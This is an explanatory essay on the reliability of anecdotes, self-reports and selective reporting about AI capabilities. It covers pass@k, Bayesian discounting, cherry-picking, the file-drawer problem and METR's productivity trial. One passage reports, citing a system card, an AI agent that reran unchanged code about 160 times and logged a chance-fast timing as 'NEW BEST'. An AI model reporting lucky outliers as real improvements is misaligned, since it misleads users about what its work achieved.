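# How far to trust anecdotes and self-reports about what AI models can do

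## What anecdotes and self-reports are, and what they are used to claim

People learn what AI models can do partly from formal tests and partly from anecdotes and self-reports. An *anecdote* here is an informal account of one or a few uses of a model, with no record of how many attempts were made. A *self-report* is a person's or organisation's estimate of its own performance, gains or product, such as an AI company's announcement that its new model has beaten its rivals on an exam. An account can be both. If someone posts that a model built their app in an hour, the post is an anecdote that includes a self-report of the time taken. Both kinds of evidence have some value, but readers often take them to show much more than they can support.

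People rely on anecdotes and self-reports for important judgements about AI. Lawrence Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), observed that people use the scores in launch announcements to decide which AI company is ahead, and often which model to use. Forecasters estimating how much AI is speeding up AI research have to rely partly on what researchers and engineers think it has done for their own work. As *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes, AI companies and regulators use capability evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, and organisations use them to judge whether it can take over particular tasks. Much of the evidence for these decisions comes from formal testing, but some of the evidence for safety decisions comes from surveys of AI companies' own staff.

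### One report, four claims

On 3 January 2026 Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google responsible for the programming interface to its Gemini models, posted on X about Claude Code, a competing product from Anthropic in which an AI model reads, writes and runs code. Google had been trying since the previous year to build distributed agent orchestrators, systems that coordinate several AI agents (models that work through a task in steps, using tools). Dogan gave Claude Code a three-paragraph description of the problem and, she wrote, "it generated what we built last year in an hour" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The post drew 5.4 million views within hours, according to PPC Land's *Google engineer's Claude Code confession rattles engineering teams*.

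The most modest reading of the post is that the model can do this at least once, which is an *existence claim*. One success establishes this if someone competent has inspected the product and the record shows what the human contributed. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues discuss trials in which an agent attempts a single long task in the real world. They warn that without careful notes on human help, a headline result can overstate how much the agent did alone. Dogan's case is an example. The next day Dogan added details, which The Decoder reported in *Google engineer says Claude Code built in one hour what her team...* (2026). Google had already built several versions of the system, the prompt drew on the best ideas to survive that work, and the result was a "toy version", not fit for production. The existence claim still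 stands, but only for rebuilding a simplified system from ideas that people had already worked out.

A reader who concludes from Dogan's post that Claude Code will usually manage such a job is making a *rate claim*, a claim that a model does something in a stated share of attempts. A rate claim requires a *denominator* (the total number of attempts), a set of tasks fixed in advance, and a rule for what counts as success. Dogan had no reason to include these in the post, and did not.

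The distance between existence and rate can be very large, and testers have separate measures for the two. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, set out both: pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then for that task

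pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k = *p*^*k*.

Suppose a model's chance of success on each attempt, *p*, is 0.3, and a user tries five times. The chance of at least one success is about 83%, and the chance of five successes is about 0.2%. Someone who posts only the best of five attempts will therefore usually have a success to show, even though the model fails on 70% of attempts.

A *comparison claim* is a claim that one model, or one version of a model, is better than another. One reply to Dogan's post made such a claim when it spoke of everyone dropping Gemini for coding. In the post as Willison quoted it, Dogan does not mention giving Gemini the same description. A fair comparison would give both models the same tasks under the same conditions, several times each, because single runs may differ by luck alone. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their own method cannot cleanly rank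 models, because with only a few runs, the variation between runs can exceed the difference between two agents.

An *effect claim* holds that using a model changes people's speed, output or results. The effect looks enormous when the hour is compared with the year, but the year included exploring several designs and failing to agree on one, and the hour began after all that. Dogan made much the same point in the clarification, saying that learning what works takes years and that building it again with that knowledge is now easy. To measure the effect, we would need to know how long Dogan would have taken to write the same toy version without Claude Code, starting with the same knowledge Dogan had that weekend. It would probably have taken a good deal less than a year, but nobody knows how much less.

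### Who makes the reports

Users and enthusiasts produce most of the anecdotes, and their main stake is attention. *The 99th Percentile Illusion in AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people share what astonishes them to gain visibility, and that an absurd failure can serve that purpose as well as a triumph. Users also post informal contests between models. Sean Goedecke, who blogs about software, describes the custom of asking two models to build the same object in the game Minecraft and posting the pictures side by side. Goedecke also describes the reliance on "vibes", the general sense of quality a person gets from using a model for a while. Not everyone has a stake in praising the model they describe. Dogan worked for a competitor of the company that the post credited, which is a reason to believe the post was sincere, though a sincere witness may still not know how many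 attempts were made in total.

Many software developers estimate their own gains from AI only because a researcher has asked them to. In early 2026, the evaluation organisation METR surveyed several hundred technical workers. It asked how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as the past month's, and how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. Developers who have spent months learning the tools may give a higher number, while those who fear for their jobs may give a lower one. METR considers the worst problem to be that people find it hard to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately, whatever they would like the answer to be.

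AI companies publish test scores and demonstrations when they release a model, partly to win customers and investors. They choose which tests to report, which rivals to include and how to prompt each model. Chan is harsh about press releases but thinks that specific statements about test performance are almost always correct. He adds that exaggeration need not be deliberate, because even the people who built a model find it difficult to know how well it performs. When an announcement is misleading, the problem is usually the broad conclusion it encourages.

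Some AI companies also survey their own staff. Anthropic has included such surveys in several of its system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. Respondents know the newest models better than almost anyone outside the company, but they are judging a product their employer sells, and the employer decides what to publish. These incentives could bias the results in either direction. A large reported gain is good advertising, but it can also be a warning that AI has begun to accelerate AI research, which may bring unwelcome scrutiny or a duty to add safeguards.

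### Why honest reports disagree

Two people can give the same model the same request, get opposite results and both describe them truthfully. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and it normally draws each one at random from a set of probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. Setting it to zero does not make the output repeatable in practice, although in theory it should. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives one reason, which is that providers process many users' requests together in batches. The differences grow with agents, because an agent that opens a different file in its second step will read different things in its third and may end up with a different solution.

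The two people may not be using the same thing, either. A name such as GPT-4 covers a family of models, and according to Chan, companies update them and sometimes swap a more capable version for one that is cheaper to run. A product name can cover even more change, because the model behind it can be replaced. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, was using it with Opus 4.5 by default. By October *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reported tests of Claude Code with Opus 5.5. Settings also matter, especially reasoning effort, which controls how much text a model works through before it answers. Where several firms offer the same model, one may run it at lower numerical precision or let it take in less text at once, and the model's capabilities can then differ materially, according to the International Network's guidance.

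A model also runs inside a *harness*, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions and decides when it should retry or stop. Claude Code is a harness. When somebody asked Dogan when Gemini would catch up, the answer was that Google was working hard on "the models and the harness". Every result from an agent therefore depends on both. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) complain that people read a single score in three incompatible ways: as a fact about the model, as a sign of progress in the field, and as a fact about the particular agent that somebody might deploy. They consider only the last well defined. An anecdote, likewise, is about a particular combination of model, harness and settings on one day. Researchers disagree about how much the harness contributes. Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks it often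 matters more than the choice among leading models. Liu and Han hold that its effect depends on the model, and that nobody should report a difference between two harnesses without also showing how much the score varies when the same harness is run again.

Results also depend on the user's skill at *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show the best it can do through prompts, tools and settings. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists techniques such as prompting a model to break a task into parts, giving it a command line or internet access, generating several answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. An expert who uses these techniques may succeed where a casual user fails. One person's failure is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot do something, and an expert's success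 may be a poor predictor of a beginner's results.

A model can also get a good result by reproducing material from its training data. *Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in that data, either word for word or closely paraphrased, and it can raise a model's score without a matching improvement on new problems. Keeping the questions secret reduces the risk. In July 2026 the US standards agency NIST announced a testing programme that withholds its data from AI companies for this reason, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Anecdotes can mislead in a similar way. If a user asks for a clone of a famous game, the training data probably contained many worked examples, so success may not carry over to an unusual program.

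### The comparison that nobody sees

Effect claims face a difficulty that better record-keeping cannot remove. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the model, and the user never observes it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave the standard statement. Let *Y*ₜ(*u*) be the outcome for a unit *u* (here, one person doing one task) with the treatment, and *Y*c(*u*) the outcome for the same unit without it. The effect of the treatment on that unit is

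*Y*ₜ(*u*) − *Y*c(*u*),

and since no one can observe both terms for the same unit, no one can observe the effect. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

In daily life, people usually assume they know what would have happened otherwise. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on concludes that the switch did it, because the room would have stayed dark. People can also try something both ways in turn, if conditions stay the same and the first try doesn't affect the second. Building software doesn't meet the second condition, because a person who has built a program once knows how to build it and will be quicker the second time, with or without AI. The hour Dogan describes had this advantage, since it came after the year Google had spent.

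The statistical way around this problem is to estimate an average effect instead of the effect in a single case. In a *randomised trial*, chance decides which people or tasks get the AI tool. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) explains that the groups are then alike, on average, in everything except access to the tool, so evaluators can confidently attribute a difference in outcomes to it. Without random assignment, keen users may pick up the tool first, or people may save it for the tasks that suit it. The comparison then can't separate the tool's effect from differences in who uses it or for which tasks. The guidance also says evaluators must describe the comparison group clearly. "Without AI" might mean with a search engine and helpful colleagues, or with neither, and the measured effect will differ between the two.

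In a *blind comparison*, the judge sees two outputs without knowing which model produced which, and so cannot favour one because of its maker's reputation. This suits claims that one model is better than another, but it does not help the judge decide what counts as better. In Goedecke's example, two models draw a pelican on a bicycle, and one drawing puts the feet on the pedals while the other includes the spokes. A trial of an AI tool is harder to blind because people know whether they have been using one. It therefore needs outcomes that do not depend on the participants' own impressions, such as recorded working time, or quality as marked by graders who do not know who had the tool. METR, which has run randomised trials, describes them as very expensive and their results as somewhat hard to translate into the quantities people care about, while a survey is cheap and can cover many more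 kinds of work.

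## How selection decides which stories are heard

A story about an AI model starts when someone decides to try the model, picks a task, and posts a result, perhaps after discarding others. Strangers then decide whether to pass it on. If any of these choices depends on how the attempt turned out, the stories people hear will differ systematically from the attempts people made. This is called a *selection effect*, and it can mislead readers badly even when every post is true.

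### From attempt to audience

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of questions, and in 2025 people began trying AI models on the unsolved ones. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 652 were still open in August 2026. The people who try this are not typical users. Hobbyists and mathematicians take part, but the most impressive results have come from inside AI companies, whose staff can use unreleased models. People who expect good results, or know how to get them, are the most likely to try, which is called *self-selection*.

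People also choose which tasks to try, and this *task selection* can make a model look better or worse than it is. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the Erdős problems AI solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. A few were famous, including the unit distance conjecture, and they call solving these a watershed. The headline "AI solves Erdős problem" is accurate for both kinds, so readers can't tell from it which kind was solved.

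*Cherry-picking* means running a model several times and keeping only the best result. GDELT Project's *AGI & LLM Reasoning* gives an example with an early image-reading model. Given a frame from a Russian news broadcast, the model linked it to the "Great Game", the nineteenth-century rivalry between Russia and the West in Central Asia. A researcher took this as a glimmer of artificial general intelligence. On a second run, the model identified the phrase as the name of a website. On a third, it correctly identified it as the title of the television programme in the picture. GDELT complains that people too often ignore disappointing reruns and report only the striking output. Someone who stops after one lucky run gives the audience the same false impression, even though they haven't discarded any results.

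Then the person decides whether to post. *Reporting bias* is the tendency to publish or withhold results depending on what they show. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) called it one of the biggest biases in judging how often AI tools succeed, because a person or company whose tool makes no progress on a problem has little reason to announce it. Tao added that when people do report failures, the reports are less likely to go viral. This is a separate bias, *amplification*, which the person who made the attempt can't control.

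The last two biases are easy to combine. Among the stories that people see,

visible odds of success = true odds of success × (chance that a success becomes visible ÷ chance that a failure does).

Suppose a model succeeds in 20% of attempts, or once for every four failures. If people are ten times as likely to post a success as a failure, there will be ten posted successes for every four posted failures, so 71% of posts will describe successes. If each posted success is also ten times as likely as a posted failure to reach a given reader, 96% of the posts that reader sees will describe successes. These ratios are invented, but similar ones would be enough to make an unreliable tool look dependable.

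Spectacular failures also spread, and even a very low failure rate can produce many of them. OpenAI reported that by July 2025 ChatGPT's users were sending 18 billion messages a week. If one message in a million drew an absurd reply, there would be 18,000 absurd replies a week. Since the stories that spread are about both the best and the worst results, a reader's view of a model may depend mostly on which accounts they follow.

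### What one success is worth

Bayes' rule, which tells people how to revise their beliefs in the light of evidence, shows how much selection costs. Suppose a reader thinks that a model is either strong or weak at some task, and then learns of evidence *E*. In odds form, the rule is

P(strong | *E*) / P(weak | *E*) = [P(strong) / P(weak)] × [P(*E* | strong) / P(*E* | weak)].

The reader's new odds that the model is strong are the old odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the model is strong than if it isn't. If the ratio is close to 1, the odds barely change, however impressive the evidence looks.

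Suppose a strong model succeeds in 20% of attempts and a weak one in 0.1%. One person promises to report the result either way, tries a model once, and reports a success. The likelihood ratio is 0.2 / 0.001 = 200, so a reader who started with even odds should now be 99.5% confident that the model is strong.

Now let 5,000 people try once each, and let only those who succeed post. The reader comes across a post and learns that at least one person has succeeded. With a strong model this was practically certain to happen. With a weak one, the probability was

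1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 0.993.

The likelihood ratio is about 1.007, and the reader's confidence should rise from 50% to 50.2%. The post could be word for word the same as the report of the person who tried once. The evidence fades as the crowd grows:

| People who try once each | Chance of at least one success, strong model | Chance of at least one success, weak model | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
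| 1 | 20% | 0.1% | 200 |
| 10 | 89% | 1.0% | 90 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 9.5% | 10.5 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 1.6 |
| 5,000 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 1.007 |

The reports become informative again once we know how many people tried. If all 5,000 people report their results, a strong model should produce about 1,000 successes and a weak one about 5, a difference too large to be luck. Each reported success multiplies the odds that the model is strong by 200, and each reported failure multiplies them by 0.8 / 0.999, or about 0.8, so it takes 24 failures to cancel one success. Counting only the successful posts isn't enough, because five of them could come from 5,000 attempts with the weak model or from 25 with the strong one.

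### Counting the failures in mathematics

Erdős problems show this well because people have started to publish the failures. In January 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported that Neel Somani had used OpenAI's model to solve problem 281. Tao called it perhaps the most unambiguous case so far of AI solving an open problem. Around the same time, he praised a database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven were recording both failed and successful attempts. The success rate on Erdős problems in the database was one or two percent. With about 600 problems open, even that rate yields 6 to 12 solutions, mostly to the easier problems, and each can make news.

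On 1 August 2026 OpenAI released AI solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, at a stated cost of under $2,000 each. Willison noticed that OpenAI hadn't mentioned how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. Adamczewski and Bloom describe announcements of this kind as "a numerator without a denominator". The ten solutions show that AI can solve some problems of this kind, but a mathematician can't use them to estimate the chance that spending $2,000 would solve an eleventh.

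To measure how often models succeed, Adamczewski and Bloom chose the problems before testing. Bloom, who runs the main catalogue of Erdős problems, picked 68 open conjectures for their interest and difficulty. Five models each made one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300 per attempt, and had to write any proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check it. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four models settled none. At GPT-6 Astra's success rate, a solution costs roughly $10,000, including the failed attempts.

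Adamczewski and Bloom also made extra attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets, and did not count them in the score. Across all attempts, Astra settled five of the 68 conjectures at least once, including two that it settled in only one attempt out of three. A company that published only those five proofs would be telling the truth, but it would leave out 172 completed attempts at 56 other conjectures, all of which failed, and a total bill of over $220,000.

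In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers in 372 groups and disclosed that it had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The 372 groups represent results on about 9% of the problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of the problems it tried. They think this is insanely impressive, but also point out that it is well below the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. Both reactions are reasonable. A success rate also depends on which problems are on the list and when it is measured. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) recorded that 17 of Bloom's 68 conjectures had been solved by someone, many of them in OpenAI's release.

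### The best of many measurements

Selection distorts numbers in the same way as stories. If someone measures the same thing repeatedly and the results vary by chance, the highest result will usually be above the true value, and the more measurements there are, the further above it will be. For *N* independent results from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected highest is

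μ + σ*e*(*N*), where *e*(10) ≈ 1.5, *e*(100) ≈ 2.5 and *e*(1,000) ≈ 3.2.

Suppose a model's score on a test averages 60 points, with a standard deviation of 2 between runs. Someone who reports the best of ten runs can expect a score of 63, and someone who reports the best of a hundred can expect 65, even though the model is the same. AI companies that choose among private test variants before publishing a score can raise their published scores in the same way.

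AI agents also single out their lucky results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview describes a session in which a user asked the model to make a program run faster. After finishing the optimisation, the model ran about 160 more experiments, rerunning identical code to try for a better time. It noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds, but also recorded a run of 7.473 microseconds, roughly two standard deviations faster, as "NEW BEST". That run was 1.4% faster than the median, though the code had not changed. If the timings are roughly normal, three or four runs in 160 should be at least that fast by luck, and the fastest should be nearly 2.7 standard deviations better than average. A user who saw only the record would have wrongly believed that the program had improved.

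Anthropic presented this as an example of how the model falls short of the company's own researchers. It found the example by searching internal reports for problems that were representative and easy to share, so this example was also selected. It shows that the model has done this, but not how often.

### Selective reporting where someone has measured it

Scientists worried about unpublished failures long before there were chatbots. In *The File Drawer Problem and Tolerance for Null Results* (1979), the psychologist Robert Rosenthal described an extreme possibility. Journals might be full of the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, while the other 95% sat in researchers' file drawers. Rosenthal also worked out how full the drawers would need to be. Take *k* published studies whose standardised results (*Z* scores) average *Z̄*. The number of unpublished studies, averaging no effect,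 that would reduce the combined result to bare statistical significance is

*X* = *k*(*kZ̄*² − 2.706) / 2.706.

*X* is the number of unreported studies needed to make the combined result non-significant. For 94 experiments on self-fulfilling prophecies, with an average *Z* of 1.014, it came to 3,263. Rosenthal thought it unlikely that so many unreported studies existed. The calculation assumes that their results average zero, and fewer would be enough if the average pointed the opposite way. Anecdotes about AI offer much less reassurance. Trying a prompt takes a minute rather than the months an experiment takes, so a popular task could easily have 3,000 unreported attempts.

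Online reviews are more like posts about AI. Nan Hu, Paul Pavlou and Jie Zhang found in *Overcoming the J-Shaped Distribution of Product Reviews* (2009) that Amazon ratings tend to cluster at five stars, with a smaller cluster at one star and few in between. When they had everyone in a group rate the same music CD, the ratings had a single peak. They proposed that people buy what they expect to like, and that buyers with moderate opinions don't bother to write reviews. The same two causes would fill a feed with triumphs and disasters even if the model's usual output was middling.

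McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, measured selective reporting in a small area of AI research. They reviewed attempts to use machine learning to solve the equations that govern fluids faster than standard numerical methods do. In a random sample of papers whose abstracts mentioned experimental results, 220 of 232 abstracts reported only positive results, 12 reported both positive and negative results, and none reported only negative results. The review covers work up to early 2023, so it is out of date on what AI can do, but the reporting habits it documents are not specific to any model.

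A lopsided count like that could mean that the methods worked, so McGreivy and Hakim compared 76 papers that claimed to beat standard methods on speed or cost with 60 papers on a technique that its users already knew was slower. Both groups had the same reason to discuss speed. In the first group, 80% of abstracts compared speeds, versus 8% in the second. Only 12% of papers in the second group gave the comparison anywhere.

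Many of the claimed wins were also doubtful. Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard method, 60 had used a weak baseline, such as a slow or needlessly precise version of that method. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method won seven. They describe their findings on reporting bias as evidence rather than proof, and they studied only one field. But people posting on social media are probably no more careful to report their failures than scientists writing for other scientists.

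### What people share from their own use

Researchers can now compare conversations that people chose to publish with conversations collected in other ways. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered 142,808 conversations from public share links for ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. WildChat, an older collection, contains conversations with a free ChatGPT service whose users had agreed in advance to have their chats recorded. The shared conversations are longer, averaging 4.62 turns against 1.61 in WildChat. An automatic filter flagged 2.9% of user messages in the shared conversations as toxic, compared with 6.05% in WildChat.

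Conversations that people choose to share also differ in topic from those collected in logs. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, used language models to label 4.3 million conversations and found political content in 18.7% of the shared ones, compared with 3.3% in WildChat and 3.9% in logs from a site where people compare models. Users took a side in 27.8% of the shared political conversations, compared with 8.2% of those in WildChat. Zu's explanation is that people share conversations with an audience in mind, and choose ones that are interesting, useful to others or expressive of who they are.

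Sharing may not account for the whole gap. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which also uses both collections, warns that they differ in geography, model versions and method of collection. Conversation length doesn't explain the gap, since among conversations with a single user message, 16.3% of the shared ones were political, compared with 2.6% of those in WildChat. Neither collection is a random sample of ordinary use, because WildChat's users were volunteers and Yan and colleagues found their links through internet archives, which filtered the shared chats further.

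These figures describe what people talk about. It would be more useful here to know whether models perform better in the conversations people publish than in the ones they don't. Yan and colleagues had a language model judge whether users got what they asked for, and it judged 88% of requests to Claude fully met, 83% of those to ChatGPT and 67% of those to Perplexity. These percentages can't be read as the products' success rates, because people may not share their failures as readily as their successes.

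Complaints need the same caution. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) draws on 163,487 Reddit posts by 82,951 users to classify the ways agents let people down. A collection that large is a good source for the kinds of failure that occur, which is how the paper uses it. The paper acknowledges that posting is self-selected and that Reddit's users may not resemble other users of agents. Readers can't work out from the posts how often agents fail, because people whose agents did the job had no reason to post.

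### Can readers allow for selection?

People know that others boast, and can discount what they read. *Good News and Bad News* (1981), by the economist Paul Milgrom, gives a strong version of this argument. Suppose a seller knows how good a product is and can prove it, but is free to keep quiet. Sensible buyers will take silence as a bad sign, so the seller with the best product discloses its quality. The seller with the next best then has to do the same to avoid being lumped in with everything worse, and so on until only the seller with the worst product has nothing to gain by disclosure. Buyers end up informed without anyone forcing the sellers to talk.

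By this argument, an AI company that publishes ten proofs and no failure count probably has a count it would rather not publish. That suspicion is fair, and it puts pressure on the company. But Milgrom's result holds only if buyers know that the seller has the information and draw the right conclusion when it is missing. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that if sellers may not have the information, a seller with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for a seller who has no information. Receivers were also not sceptical enough of senders who stayed silent in laboratory experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021).

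If the number of attempts is unknown, a sceptical reader can avoid being misled by discounting a reported success, but can't recover what the missing failures would have shown. For the strong and weak models discussed earlier, suppose the reader thinks it 90% likely that a success came from one person who tried once and would have reported either way, and 10% likely that it came from a crowd of 5,000 who post only successes. The chance of seeing a success is then 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28 if the model is strong, and 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.993 ≈ 0.10 if it is weak. The likelihood ratio drops from 200 to 2.8, or to 1.2 if the two explanations are equally likely.

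Someone at a company at least knows the number and can be asked for it, and OpenAI did give one in October. None of the 5,000 people on social media knows how many others tried, so they aren't concealing it. Sometimes a platform's records can fill the gap. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 635,886 sessions of coding agents at work on GitHub, the site where many programmers keep their code. It did not need developers to opt in, and it kept the failed sessions. Its records cover one platform's agents in popular public projects, so they leave out private work and everyday chatbot use.

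## How well people judge the time AI saves them

Even if everyone reported every attempt, stories about saved time could still be wrong, because people have to guess how long the job would have taken without AI. Researchers can check these guesses only by measuring the time saved separately. METR did this with software developers in 2025 and found that, on average, the developers thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

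### METR's trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 software developers who regularly work on open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and broke up any likely to take more than about two hours. They forecast how long each job would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that job.

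When the coin flip allowed AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none, and most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Otherwise, they had to work without generative AI. METR paid them $150 an hour, and they logged their time and usually recorded their screens. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. In an exit survey, METR asked them how much AI had changed the time they took. METR also gave outside experts a detailed description of the trial, asked them to predict the result, and paid them more for accurate answers.

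| Source of the figure | Change in completion time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| The developers, before the tasks | −24% |
| The developers, after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, though the data are reasonably compatible with an increase of anywhere from 2% to 39% (the 95% confidence interval). The developers had expected AI to save them about a quarter of their time, and after weeks of experience they still believed it had saved them a fifth.

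The measured times were also self-reports, since METR took them from the developers' own logs, but the recordings support them. On the tasks with usable recordings, Becker and colleagues found a slowdown of 24% using the logs and 25% using the length of the recordings. Developers could also tell long jobs from short ones in advance. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it was not. They misjudged how the time a task took with AI compared with the time it would have taken without it. If a task would have taken 100 minutes without AI and took 119 with it, a developer who remembers the 119 minutes correctly but believes AI saved 20% must think the task would otherwise have taken 149.

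### How METR estimated and tested the effect

Chance had given the AI group slightly harder tasks. Going by the developers' own forecasts, they would have taken 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 for the other group. A plain comparison of average times therefore exaggerates the slowdown, putting it at 34%. To correct for this, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

log *T* = α + β*A* + δ log *F* + ε.

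Here *T* is the time a task took, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time it would take without AI, *A* is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, and ε is everything else that affected the time. The coefficient β measures the difference between the two groups on tasks with the same forecast. The percentage change in time is *e*^β − 1, so a β of about 0.174 gives the 19%. Developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so its outcome could not have influenced the forecasts. Several other methods of calculation gave similar results.

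The result surprised METR, which examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence that five contributed. The developers knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add, and they lost more time on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects were large and complicated. They also depended on unwritten knowledge, such as which odd-looking line of code has to stay because old data needs it. The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and one spent at least an hour on an AI attempt before discarding it and starting again by hand. Finally, the developers were too optimistic about the AI. They were free not to use it and could have stopped if they had noticed that it was slowing them down, so their misjudgment may have caused part of the slowdown.

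The evidence was unclear for another ten explanations. For example, some developers said they overused AI because they were in the study, but those who reported normal use were slowed down too. METR found evidence against the remaining six. Developers had mostly used the leading models of the day, and they rarely used AI when it was forbidden (it appeared in three of 54 recordings of such tasks). Becker and colleagues call this whole analysis speculative because the trial was too small for firm conclusions about subgroups.

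### Objections to the trial

Sixteen developers is a small sample, even though they did 246 tasks between them. When Becker and colleagues recalculated the interval to also allow for chance in which developers took part, it became somewhat wider. The original interval begins at a 2% slowdown, so the evidence that AI slowed these developers down is not overwhelming. The evidence that they misjudged its effect is stronger, because even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving they estimated.

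The projects were also unusual, as METR agrees. Its results are compatible with AI saving a lot of time on small new programs or in unfamiliar code. One participant, using a feature called Git hooks for the first time, thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. Another later admitted withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without it. If others did the same, the trial left out some of the work for which AI was most useful.

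Critics also pointed out that only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Those who had were slowed down about as much as those who had not, and developers did not visibly improve during their first 50 hours with it. The one developer initially recorded as having more than 50 hours of experience was roughly 25% faster with AI. After the paper appeared online, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the study. AI had slowed this developer down, and including them brings the estimate for the most experienced group to about zero. The apparent benefit of experience was therefore partly due to a mistaken self-report, but the corrected estimate is also weak evidence because it is based on only two developers.

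Developers were paid by the hour, so they had little reason to hurry. But they earned the same rate with and without AI, so hourly pay could explain the difference only if it slowed them down more when they had AI.

Quentin Anthony, one of four developers in the trial whom AI sped up, took 38% less time with it, according to The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025). Anthony thought that others treated AI as a "magic bullet" and kept prompting a model when they should give up, because it often seems close to a solution. Anthony advises limiting the time spent on each attempt, starting new chats often and choosing models for their particular strengths. This may be good advice, but the trial can't confirm that it explains Anthony's result. Developers completed about 15 tasks each on average, so luck could account for much of the variation between them.

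The other participant maintains a large project alone and did nine tasks with AI allowed. The agent kept ignoring the project's conventions, so the participant had to check its work constantly. One job the participant had expected to take half an hour took more than four hours, and the participant's first thought was that it might have taken even longer without AI. Getting the agent to write repetitive tests became a kind of game, which was more fun than writing them by hand but, the participant suspected, no faster.

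### What has aged and what may not have

The 19% slowdown comes mostly from tasks that developers did in February and March 2025. AI companies have since released several generations of much stronger models and coding agents. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, it estimated that developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, though METR (2026) considers the new data unreliable because many developers refused to work without AI. Even when the original result was new, METR (2025) was concerned that people would take it to mean that AI tools were not useful in general. Citing it today as evidence that AI slows programmers down is a worse mistake, because it also ignores how much the tools have improved.

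The error in self-judgement is more likely to last. A stronger model may save more time, but its users still can't see how long the work would have taken without it. This is a reason to expect the error to continue, though its size may have changed. It would also be unsafe to correct other people's estimates using METR's figures. The developers believed they were working 1.25 times as fast as they would have without AI, when the measured figure was 0.84, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. An error of that size makes a small loss look like a gain, but someone who reports working five times as fast and is wrong by the same factor is still working more than three times as fast. Nobody knows whether the same factor applies to gains that large.

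People who know about the gap may also answer differently. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in its later survey of technical workers, and METR (2026) suspects they had its earlier findings in mind.

The trial also shows that self-reports can contain useful information even when their average is wrong. Developers were not slowed down on the tasks where they had forecast the largest savings, and they lost more time on tasks where they had forecast smaller ones. They had some idea of where AI would help most, but thought it helped on nearly every task.

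### The efficiency-gain illusion

Programming in a huge project is a special case. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people make similar mistakes on ordinary tasks, in three preregistered experiments with a total of 2,691 American adults. The 24 tasks were ones that people can finish alone in under five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake, or reviewing a water bottle. The AI was a chatbot running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

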